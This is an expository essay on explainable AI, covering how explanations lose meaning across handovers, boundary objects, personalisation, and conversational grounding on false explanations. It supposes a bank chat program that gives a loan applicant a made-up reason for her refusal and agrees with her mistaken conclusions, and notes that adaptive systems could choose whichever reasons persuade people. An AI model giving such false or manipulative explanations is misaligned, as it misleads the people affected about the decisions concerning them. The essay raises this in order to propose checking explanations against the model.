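A doctor may receive an explanation from an AI system and pass it on to a patient, who then tells her family. Suppose a model labels a scan "suspicious" whenever it estimates the chance of cancer at more than 5%. A radiologist who knows this tells the patient's doctor that the scan is suspicious. The doctor repeats the word to the patient, who concludes she probably has cancer. The radiologist and the doctor may have understood each other well enough to arrange another test, but the patient has a different purpose and needs the number.

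Small losses can also add up. If each of three handovers independently preserved the meaning in 90% of cases, all three together would preserve it in about 73% (0.9³).

*AI Explanations as Boundary Objects* (2026) uses a case study of diagnostic communication to argue that designing explanations separately for each group overlooks this chain. A *boundary object* is something several groups can use together even though each understands it differently. The paper recommends that the groups develop a shared vocabulary, negotiate explanations over several rounds and continue to oversee how people use them. It also proposes new measures, including how well the groups' interpretations agree, how much translation an explanation requires and whether people can contest it.

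These recommendations can conflict with personalisation. If the bank's system told each person only what they didn't know, the applicant might hear about the mortgage and the loan officer might hear about the applicant's income. When they met, each might think the system had given the other a different reason for the refusal. Spillner and colleagues recognise that medical and legal explanations may have to be the same for different users. A bank could give everyone the same short account of the decision, then add whatever each person needs to understand it.

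### Agreeing on something false

Successful conversational grounding doesn't guarantee that what the parties agree on is true. Suppose the bank's chat program has no access to the credit model and tells the applicant that the bank refused her because of her unstable job history. She asks whether two job changes in a year count as unstable, and the program says they do. She concludes that she should stay in her present job for two years, and the program agrees. The applicant and the program have understood each other, even though the bank never considered her job history.

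A false explanation can meet Clark and Brennan's criterion because the criterion concerns whether the listener has understood what the speaker meant. The gap measure that Rohlfing's group proposed has the same limitation. If the explainer's goal *G*(*t*) contains a false belief about the model, good monitoring and scaffolding will lead the applicant to that belief more efficiently.

Meske and colleagues inadvertently provide an example. They imagine a hospital system that recommends a lower dose of blood pressure medication, and contrast its SHAP scores (+0.12 for age, −0.08 for recent blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function) with a more helpful explanation in words. This explanation is that the patient's blood pressure has been good and that her kidneys need gentler treatment. It leaves out age, and it gives both blood pressure and kidney function as reasons for the lower dose, although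 the opposite signs of their scores mean that they pushed the model's output in opposite directions. A nurse could discuss this explanation at length and come away with a sensible view of the treatment but a false view of the model. Meske and colleagues say that their approach answers a different question from "How did the algorithm decide?", so a system would have to make clear to users which question its explanations answer.

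Conversation can also make a false explanation harder to resist. Accepting a fluent answer takes less effort than disputing it, and a system that learns which reasons a person finds convincing can choose those. *Social explainable AI* (Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues, 2026) includes a chapter on manipulation and deception, and on whether adaptive and social explanations make these risks worse.

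A bank could reduce the danger by connecting the chat program to the credit model. When the applicant concludes that she should stay in her job for two years, the system could rerun her application with a longer job history and everything else unchanged. The model would still reject it, showing that the explanation was false. The system could also test a proposal to owe no more than €20,000 and earn a certain amount more. Such tests cover only the cases somebody tries, but they turn her conclusions into predictions about the model, which can prove wrong even if she and the chat program agree on them.
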